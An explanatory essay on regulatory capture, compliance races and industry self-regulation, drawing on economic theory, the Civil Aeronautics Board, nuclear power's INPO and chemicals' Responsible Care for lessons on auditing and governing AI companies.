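# Regulatory capture and compliance races in high-stakes industries, and their lessons for AI governance

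## What regulatory capture and compliance races are

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. In a compliance race, firms, auditors or jurisdictions compete for business by doing, or asking for, the least that still counts as compliance. Either can weaken a check on a powerful firm while leaving it formally in place.

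The subject has become pressing for AI because the law is starting to require outside audits. Illinois will require yearly third-party audits of large developers of the most advanced models from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statutory text quoted by DLA Piper (2026) requires the developer itself to hire the auditor, so the company being audited will choose who audits it.

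### The chain of oversight

Safety rules often reach a firm through several organisations. A legislature passes a statute. A regulator, an agency with powers under that statute, turns it into detailed rules and enforces them. A standard setter, often a committee of technical experts, defines which measurements count as meeting the rules. An accreditor decides which auditors are competent to make those measurements. An auditor then makes them, and the firm builds the product and supplies the records and samples.

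Suppose a country requires toys to pass a laboratory test before sale, and companies there make a children's building set held together by small magnets. A child who swallows two of the magnets can be seriously injured, so the plastic needs to hold them firmly. The toy makers can lobby the legislature to exempt sets labelled for ages 14 and over. They can argue for a slow recall procedure at the regulator, or offer a job to the official who runs recalls. Their engineers may outnumber everyone else on the standards committee and choose a drop test that existing products already pass. The accreditor may depend on fees from the laboratories it approves, and so hesitate to withdraw approval from one. The laboratory may be reluctant to fail a set because it wants next year's testing contract. A production manager can also send the laboratory a sample with better glue than the sets sold in shops.

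Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, list 15 such channels of influence. Some act directly on legislators and officials, while others work through intermediaries such as academics, journalists, auditors and standards bodies. Wei and colleagues call pressure on auditors and standards bodies "private regulator capture". Borges, in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, separates influence on rules before they take effect from influence on enforcement afterwards, and points out that early influence has an advantage because a firm that helped to shape a rule need not spend money on escaping it.

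Audits are first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a firm checks itself, as when the toy maker's quality department tests the glue. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, as when a supermarket chain sends its own inspector to the toy factory. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the firm nor its customer, such as the independent laboratory, checks the firm against a stated standard. In many industries, the audited firm still chooses and pays the third-party auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. In credit rating it is called issuer-pays, because the issuer of a bond pays the agency that rates it.

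### Two senses of capture, and a test

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economic literature, defines the term in a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow sense fits an electricity company and its price commission, but it excludes the capture of legislatures and private laboratories. The broad sense includes nearly all successful lobbying, even when it benefits the public. Writers mix the two senses. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), for example, quotes them in a footnote as a single definition, joined by an ellipsis.

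The definition in general use below comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and falls between Dal Bó's two. Regulation, "in law or application", must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. It must do so consistently or repeatedly, which excludes the single bad decision, and the industry's own intent and action must bring the movement about. From this Carpenter and Moss derive a test with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

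- set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a workable measure, which is the public interest as expressed in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency drifts from its mandate, but helps little when the industry shaped the statute. In a young field, people may also not agree on what regulation is for. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about the proper goals of AI regulation and found 14 distinct goals in their answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and the next most common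 goal came up in seven.

Most accusations fail on the third part. Showing that an industry benefited from a policy, or had a motive to seek it, does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only one interested observer's prediction. In a more recent case, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to US cotton dust limits once they had met them, and presumed that the firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, public support or the many points at which American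 lawmaking can stall would also have kept the limits in place.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for capture. They judge that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled airlines' entry to the market, is the American case that comes closest to meeting it. Even there they call proof "elusive" that the airlines' own actions caused the shift in their favour. They accept that so strict a standard may miss real capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. The standard is most likely to miss cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook through shared background, status and daily contact, without any bribe or bargain. Carpenter and Moss count it only where firms deliberately set out to produce it. A regulator may therefore be a poor check on an industry even if no one can prove it is captured.

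Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. Capture varies in direction too. The economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, had in mind rules that keep competitors out. "Corrosive" capture instead weakens rules or their enforcement. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared corrosive capture in AI, though most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

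The test helps in reading newer and larger claims. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, including lobbying, the framing of public debate and contentious readings of existing law. They state that the study does not try to measure how much capture occurs. The count is good evidence that companies are active in these ways, but it does not establish how much policy changed or that the companies caused the change.

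### Failures that are not capture

Suppose the magnet sets injure children and the regulator does nothing. If the legislature gave it two inspectors for a whole country's toys, the obvious explanation is under-funding. That is part of regulatory capture only if toy makers worked to keep the budget small, and Wei and colleagues list underfunded agencies among the possible results of capture. If the regulator's engineers misjudged how fast the plastic turns brittle, the failure is an honest error. The distinction matters because a ban on hiring former toy executives would fix neither problem, whereas more inspectors would address the under-funding and a better ageing test would address the error.

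Consultation is harder to separate from capture. Regulators need to know how products work, and the people who know best often work for the industry, so Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can spend money on pure rent-seeking, which only pulls the agency's preferences toward its own, or on activities that also produce information and so reduce uncertainty about policy. The prospect of influence can give the industry a reason to produce more of that information. Making the agency immune to capture is therefore not generally the best choice, even for a politician overseeing it who shares none of the industry's aims. The result is theoretical and does not show how often the benefit of the information outweighs the harm from capture.

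California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is a borderline case of capture. According to Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific statutes, a wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative with strong privacy protections, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. While a new state agency was writing the detailed rules, large technology firms commented on the drafts, funded white papers and hired former officials. Dickinson uses the episode to illustrate the risk of capture, but adds that everyone may have acted in good faith and that the law did expand users' rights. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry's action is documented, and policy did shift if measured against the ballot initiative. The first part of the test is unmet because nobody has shown that the initiative represented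 the public interest, and Dickinson does not claim that it would have made good policy.

### Compliance races

Compliance races can occur between firms, between auditors, or between jurisdictions. A toy maker that uses the cheapest glue that will pass the drop test can undercut a rival that uses better glue, and the rival has to follow or lose sales. A testing laboratory that interprets borderline results generously keeps clients that a stricter laboratory loses. A government can attract importers by inspecting fewer crates at its port.

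Banking provides a real example of the last. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. The evidence for AI is thinner so far. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies, which shows pressure to lower standards but not that standards have fallen.

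Unlike capture, a race does not require an industry to campaign for leniency. A laboratory may go easy on a client for fear of losing it, even if the client has never complained. Capture can occur without competition, since an industry can capture the only regulator in the country. The two often occur together, as when a firm tells its laboratory that a rival has offered gentler terms. Competition can also make checks stricter. If parents could tell strict laboratories from lax ones and paid more for toys with the strict mark, laboratories would gain by being strict. The effect of competition depends largely on who picks the checker and what that person wants from the check.

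### The paid auditor's choice

Simple arithmetic captures the temptation under auditee-pays. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and knows that the client will leave if the report mentions it. Let F be the future fees that a lenient report protects, p the chance that someone later exposes the leniency, and L the auditor's loss if that happens, counting fines, damages, other clients and perhaps the licence to practise. A strict report costs the auditor F. A lenient report saves F, at an expected cost of p times L. Leniency therefore pays when

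F > p × L, or equivalently when p < F ÷ L.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor keeps $10 million in fees by being lenient but loses $100 million if exposed. Leniency is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, half the fees the auditor keeps, but at 20% it rises to $20 million and exceeds them.

Reforms differ in which of the three quantities they change. F falls if a public body assigns the auditor, if the auditor serves a fixed term that the client can neither cut short nor renew, or if the auditor is banned from selling the client other services. Back-checks (repeat inspections of a sample of audited sites to test whether the auditor reported truthfully), publication of audit reports and protection for whistleblowers raise p. Heavier fines, civil liability and the threat of losing a licence raise L. The table starts from the 5% case and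 changes one quantity at a time. All figures are invented, and money is in millions of dollars.

| Situation | F | p | L | Expected loss (p × L) | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays the auditor | 10 | 5% | 100 | 5 | +5 |
| Public body assigns the auditor, so fewer fees depend on the client's goodwill | 2 | 5% | 100 | 5 | −3 |
| Back-checks triple the chance of exposure | 10 | 15% | 100 | 15 | −5 |
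| Law triples the penalty | 10 | 5% | 300 | 15 | −5 |
| Auditor has only $40 million to lose | 10 | 5% | 40 | 2 | +8 |

The last row shows a limit on penalties. A court can order a small audit firm to pay $300 million, but the firm cannot lose more than it has, so a fine above that amount adds no deterrence unless the partners are personally liable. Because the expected loss is p times L, even a severe penalty deters little when exposure is very unlikely. This is usually the case with rare disasters. Most lenient reports are never followed by an accident that would expose them, so p stays low unless someone investigates. Lowering F instead reduces the gain from leniency, and an auditor with no fees at stake has no reason to be lenient at any value of p.

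The inequality assumes that the auditor has seen the fault and weighs the consequences of reporting it. Some auditors would report it whatever they stood to lose. Others, after years of friendly dealings with a client, may sincerely fail to recognise it as a fault, and a higher L would have little effect on them.

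## The view that regulation ends up serving the industry it governs

Economists who hold this view expect a regulator to serve the industry it regulates, because the industry has more at stake in the rules than anyone else and is better organised to influence them. An essay in Chicago Booth Review illustrates the imbalance with the American railroads of 1890, which had 700,000 employees and $10 billion in capital. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, had five commissioners, a staff of 61 and a budget of $150,000. An agency that small could hardly have governed the railroads against their will. On this argument, businesses must have brought about or accepted most of the rules they live under, and a new AI agency would probably end up working for the largest AI companies.

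### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treats regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries demand. Politicians have the state's power to coerce, and Stigler lists four uses of it that an industry may seek:

- a direct subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail payments that US airlines received through 1968;
- control over the entry of new rivals;
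- measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements, as when butter producers want less margarine on sale and airlines support public spending on airports;
- price-fixing, which a large group of firms can rarely keep up without the state's help.

Stigler argues that a powerful industry usually prefers barriers against competitors to cash subsidies. His example is the quota system that limited US oil imports. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But cash would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. He therefore predicts that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

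Voters tolerate such rules because each voter loses little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and raises the annual profits of ten firms by $40 million each. The public loses $500 million and the firms gain $400 million, so the country is worse off. But a household's time is worth too much to spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $5, while each firm could sensibly spend millions defending it. Ten firms can also organise more easily than 100 million households. Elections do little to correct this, since people vote for representatives who decide thousands of questions, and most voters have no reason to learn about any one of them.

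Stigler tested the idea on state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads by the early 1930s. Every state had such limits by then, but they varied widely. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. All three relationships were statistically significant, and the first two fit his theory well. But a legislature acting for the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, since heavy trucks damage poor ones. The test therefore shows that organised interests affected the limits, but not that they alone determined them.

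### Peltzman's and Yandle's amendments

In Stigler's account, one group wins and everyone else pays. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, modelled a regulator who wants as large a political majority as possible:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here M is the majority, N is the number of potential voters and n is the number in the favoured group. The term f is the net probability that a member of that group supports the regulator, which rises with the member's gain. The term h is the net probability that someone outside the group opposes the regulator, which rises with that person's loss.

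Peltzman's model implies that a regulator will not give an industry everything it wants. Suppose an airline can sell 200 − P seats at a fare of P dollars, and carrying an extra passenger costs it nothing. Its most profitable fare is $100, which brings in $10,000. A $90 fare would bring in $9,900. Raising the fare from $90 to $100 therefore earns the airline only $100 more, but each remaining passenger pays 11% more and may blame the regulator. A regulator who cares about votes will choose a lower fare than a perfectly organised private cartel would. Peltzman also shows that a regulator can gain by subsidising some customers and burdening some producers, so that no single group controls the agency.

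Peltzman's amendment makes the theory more realistic and harder to refute. Evidence that an agency regularly hurt its industry would count against Stigler's version, but Peltzman's allows an agency to serve many combinations of organised groups.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation of how such rules win public support. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can defend the ban with the Baptists' moral argument while the bootleggers quietly profit. Sincere advocates of AI safety could similarly end up supporting the same rules as a company that wants to burden its rivals. However, the bootleggers' support does not show that the ban is bad, because Sunday drinking might be harmful.

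### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which Congress created in 1938, decided which airlines could fly each route between American states and what fares they could charge. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had never let a new trunk line, or major long-distance airline, into the market. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk lines to ten. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) cites considerable evidence that the board protected existing airlines from new ones and allowed domestic fares as much as 50 to 100% above what they would have been without regulation.

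Some states had their own, fairly independent policies on flights within their borders. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, Levine compared fares on such routes within large states, including a $22.50 flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco, with the Civil Aeronautics Board's fares. He concluded that airline regulation did not benefit consumers.

The airlines did not keep all the extra money. Since they could not undercut one another, they competed in other ways, and unions won higher wages. According to an essay from FEE, a free-market foundation, the way the board calculated permitted profits helped pass much of the gain to workers and manufacturers. This split fits Peltzman's model better than Stigler's.

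The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 freed interstate passenger airlines from most controls on entry and prices, and provided for the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, reports that fares generally fell and services increased afterwards. This supports the charge that the old rules harmed passengers. But deregulation also poses a problem for the theory, because an industry that had acquired such valuable rules should have been able to keep them.

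McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, accepts that a sound economic theory of regulation should explain deregulation too. He describes an account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk in which politicians used hearings to expose the protection of airlines, and economists and reform-minded appointees helped end it. One of those appointees, Alfred Kahn, chaired the supposedly captured agency, the CAB, in 1977 and 1978. Kahn (1979), in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, shared the critics' diagnosis, agreeing with Stigler that regulated monopoly offers an irresistible opportunity to use prices to redistribute income.

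Peltzman tells a similar story about trucks and railroads in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022). In 1971 he served on a government committee planning to deregulate both. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to stop because truckers and their union had frightened too many members. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the committee's 1971 agenda. Peltzman attributes the reversal to inflation, which made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions Congress was spending on bankrupt railroads. He concludes that the status quo is hard to change until it becomes too expensive, and admits that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

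The CAB is therefore strong evidence that regulation can benefit an industry for decades at the public's expense. It is weaker evidence that the industry's own actions brought this about, which is the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because high fares show that the airlines gained from the rules but not that they caused them. It is poor evidence that such an arrangement must last.

### Shutting rivals out and weakening the rules

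Entry barriers need a different remedy from corrosive capture, which weakens or delays rules. Repealing the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules on entry helped passengers, but repealing a safety rule that lobbyists have already weakened would usually give the lobbyists the rest of what they wanted.

The two forms also leave different evidence. If established firms want a barrier, we should see them support costly rules and small firms oppose them. If firms want weaker rules, we should see them lobby for exemptions, higher thresholds and later deadlines. A company can sometimes do both at once. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large AI companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new compliance spending while their competitors had to catch up.

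In September 2026, the commentator Erick Erickson argued in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that proposals by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would keep new competitors out of AI. In an essay, Amodei had proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices. He also wanted Congress to require third-party audits and, for antitrust reasons, the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused supporters of the idea of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Erickson agreed, and added that a large company can easily pay the fixed cost of an audit while a startup cannot. Amodei's essay left out legal liability for harm, which, unlike that fixed cost, would grow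 with the harm a company's products cause.

Erickson shows that Anthropic could gain from the proposal. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down alongside its competitors would also need help with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors even when their motives are good. The request is therefore consistent with either self-interest or sincerity. Since it is a proposal rather than a change in policy, it is at most evidence of attempted capture.

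Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly against a central AI regulator. He expects officials to defer to AI companies on technical questions, often without any corruption, because the companies know much more. Yet he concedes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other professions and industries that AI threatens, including law, medicine, education, finance and the media. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Such restrictions would fit Stigler's third use of state power, which he illustrated with butter producers. Ball would leave these disputes to legislatures and have competing private bodies certify AI developers.

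Other critics accuse the companies of weakening rules. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to broaden the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the computing thresholds that define an advanced model. Birhane and colleagues point to the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry took part in the drafting, and the text was weakened over successive drafts until its protections for human rights became optional. A change in a rule's text is stronger evidence of capture than a count of meetings, but proof would also require showing that the companies caused the change and that the earlier draft served the public better.

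### What studies of AI policy have found

Researchers have looked for industry influence on AI policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles and analysing comments sent to regulators. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others outside the AI developers. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and control of information in nine. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation to affect competition.

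That last figure counts against the charge that AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors, though less than it did in 2024. One interviewee thought the companies were not yet seeking barriers because they had not commercialised their products, but by the time of Erickson's column, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars, a reason that has held up better. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews are useful evidence of how well-placed observers saw the companies' lobbying, but they cannot show that the lobbying changed a rule.

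Birhane and colleagues sorted possible forms of influence into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. They sampled 25 articles from a collection about regulation and capture and found 75 Reuters articles through a systematic search around three international AI summits. Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences. On the first pass, their choices of mechanisms were identical for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35.

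Their results depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters set. The total of 249 instances also includes companies' breaches of privacy, copyright and labour law, which are different from influencing what the law requires. The arguments that accompanied these activities are more informative. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, which are arguments for weaker rules and not for a licensing barrier. However, news articles could reveal only what companies did in public or what journalists found out.

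*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines written comments to US federal agencies to find out whether businesses were using superior technical information to dominate the process. The study collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and analysed the 2,664 that remained after removing short comments, duplicates and unsuitable files. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

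Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through information. Citations measure this imperfectly, because a company's main advantage is its knowledge of its own systems, and it can make claims about those systems without citing anything. Companies can also rely on private meetings, or leave the legal argument to trade associations, which cited more legal and government sources than individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether comments changed the final rules, because many of the proposals had not led to any.

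Research on other subjects shows that test is difficult. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others who found that businesses' comments disproportionately influenced final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups while rejecting what they asked for.

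### How far the general case reaches

Some of the evidence that launched the economists' critique was wrong. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without regulation and found a difference of less than 5%. Many economists took this as a sign that regulation did not work. Peltzman, in Chicago Booth Review (1993), reports that they had miscoded the variable for regulation. The corrected data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though the result remained statistically weak.

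Industries also fight many of the rules that later govern them. Peltzman's examples in Lancieri and colleagues' collection include the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. He now thinks that capture theory explains little about why regulation begins and more about what happens afterwards, when regulators are sure to hear from the industry but other groups have to organise to be heard. A critique in ProMarket faults Stigler for treating a regulator as either subservient to business or free of its influence. It also faults him for treating the state as a single body, when legislatures and agencies have different motives.

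The legal historian William Novak makes a related objection in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that Americans feared private control of public power long before economists wrote about capture, and that reformers around 1900 created regulatory commissions partly to curb corporations that already had too much influence over legislatures and courts. If he is right, abolishing a regulator may move an industry's influence elsewhere.

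Erickson's argument about fixed costs depends on which companies a law covers. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in sales, but 0.004% for a company with $50 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from this burden. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, for whom the same audit would cost less than 0.4% of revenue. Ball warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will gradually cover smaller companies as models with those characteristics become ordinary. A revenue threshold avoids most of that problem. It does not address Erickson's complaint about antitrust law, because an antitrust exemption could let the largest companies limit competition among themselves even if no startup had to pay for an audit.

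## The view that the industry should police itself

If regulators tend to serve the companies they oversee, one response is to have the companies oversee one another. Most of the people who understand a complex technology work for the firms that build it, and governments can rarely match the salaries those firms pay. Firms can also change a shared standard faster than a legislature can change a law. The public often blames a whole industry for one firm's accident, so each firm has a selfish reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

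The White House favours self-policing for AI, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework for AI requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies worried about a dire situation had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". This overlooks the main difficulty, which is that a company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry and may take its customers.

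The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives outsiders a larger role but leaves the developers in charge. Under its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors may repeat a developer's tests, review its methods or try to break its safeguards using their own techniques. These assessments can "complement – but do not replace" the developer's internal processes, and the developer decides when to involve assessors and how deeply. The Forum acknowledged that few organisations could do this work rigorously and that technical standards for it did not yet exist.

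How well a company polices itself depends on how freely staff can disagree with their managers. OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation and against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) then examined OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of the group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and the board relied on that group for its information. Caputo recommended protecting such staff from dismissal and funding them separately, but thought outside regulation would still be necessary.

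### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best precedent for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". Two months later, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it, according to INPO's own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The report comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which keeps its own resident inspectors at the plants.

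*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's methods because the commission was considering them as a model for offshore drilling. INPO then inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

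INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

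Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, also charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have put its cover at risk. Devanney points out in a blog post on INPO's effectiveness that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, had also in effect made the utilities insurers of each other.

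INPO's members pay for its inspections, but they cannot switch to a more lenient inspector. In the earlier calculation for paid auditors, F (the fees that a lenient report protects) is therefore close to zero for any one plant. The industry as a whole still has influence, because a board made up mainly of utility executives approves INPO's budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality and has criticised some inspections as too lax.

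INPO's relationship with the regulator mattered most at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep at work. INPO found the owner's response inadequate and sent more letters and inspectors. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first report. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the episode as proof of INPO's power, but the episode also shows that private pressure alone failed for years to fix a dangerous plant.

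INPO's current policy is to tell a utility about any breach of federal rules and to make sure the NRC learns of it if the utility does not report it. INPO keeps plants' grades and evaluation reports confidential, arguing that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could use what they said. The public therefore has to trust INPO's account of how well the system works.

### Why it worked

INPO attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, a focus on safety, industry support, accountability, independence and confidentiality. Most of these describe how INPO runs itself. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation, gives more weight to the utilities' dependence on one another. Drawing on Rees's work, King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, add that the companies were few, that regulation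 limited competition between them and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Together with the insurance arrangements, these accounts suggest five conditions:

- There are few enough firms for their leaders to know and press one another.
- A serious accident at one firm threatens all of them.
- A common insurer sees the grades and charges accordingly.
- A public regulator can shut down a firm that ignores its peers.
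- Firms do not compete over the things that inspectors see and grade.

A crisis can create some of these conditions. Before Three Mile Island, officials told Rees, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The conditions can also weaken as new companies enter the industry. INPO's 22 members are existing plant operators and builders, but newcomers are now designing small reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that INPO has had little communication with some of the new vendors, many of which are developing very small "microreactors".

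The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but only as a supplement to government oversight. It noted that oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities, used less standardised technology and might not want competitors' staff to see proprietary methods. It also thought the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, was unsuitable because it had long lobbied against stricter safety rules.

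### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry regulated itself through a trade association. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

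Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A firm could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for non-compliance, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

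King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used the toxic emissions data that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving when its average score fell from one year to the next.

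Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale whose standard deviation across firms was 0.8. A second model compared firms with their own records before and after they joined or left, and found no statistically significant difference. Few firms joined or left, so this model could have missed a real effect. The results are good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

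The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could easily have looked successful to anyone studying only its members. INPO's effect is also hard to judge, because emergency reactor shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s but every US operator belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

Adverse selection can explain why a programme without sanctions attracts poor performers. Suppose membership costs $0.5 million a year and makes campaigners and officials less suspicious of a firm. This is worth $1 million to a clean firm and $3 million to a dirty one, which has more to hide. Cleaning up would cost the dirty firm $5 million. If nobody checks, it can join without cleaning up and gain $2.5 million. If the programme inspects members and expels those that break the rules, the dirty firm would have to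 spend $5.5 million in all to get a $3 million benefit, so it stays out. The clean firm gains $0.5 million either way. Without inspections, the public may eventually learn that membership means little, and clean firms then have less reason to stay. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving, perhaps because outsiders could not easily tell which firms were clean.

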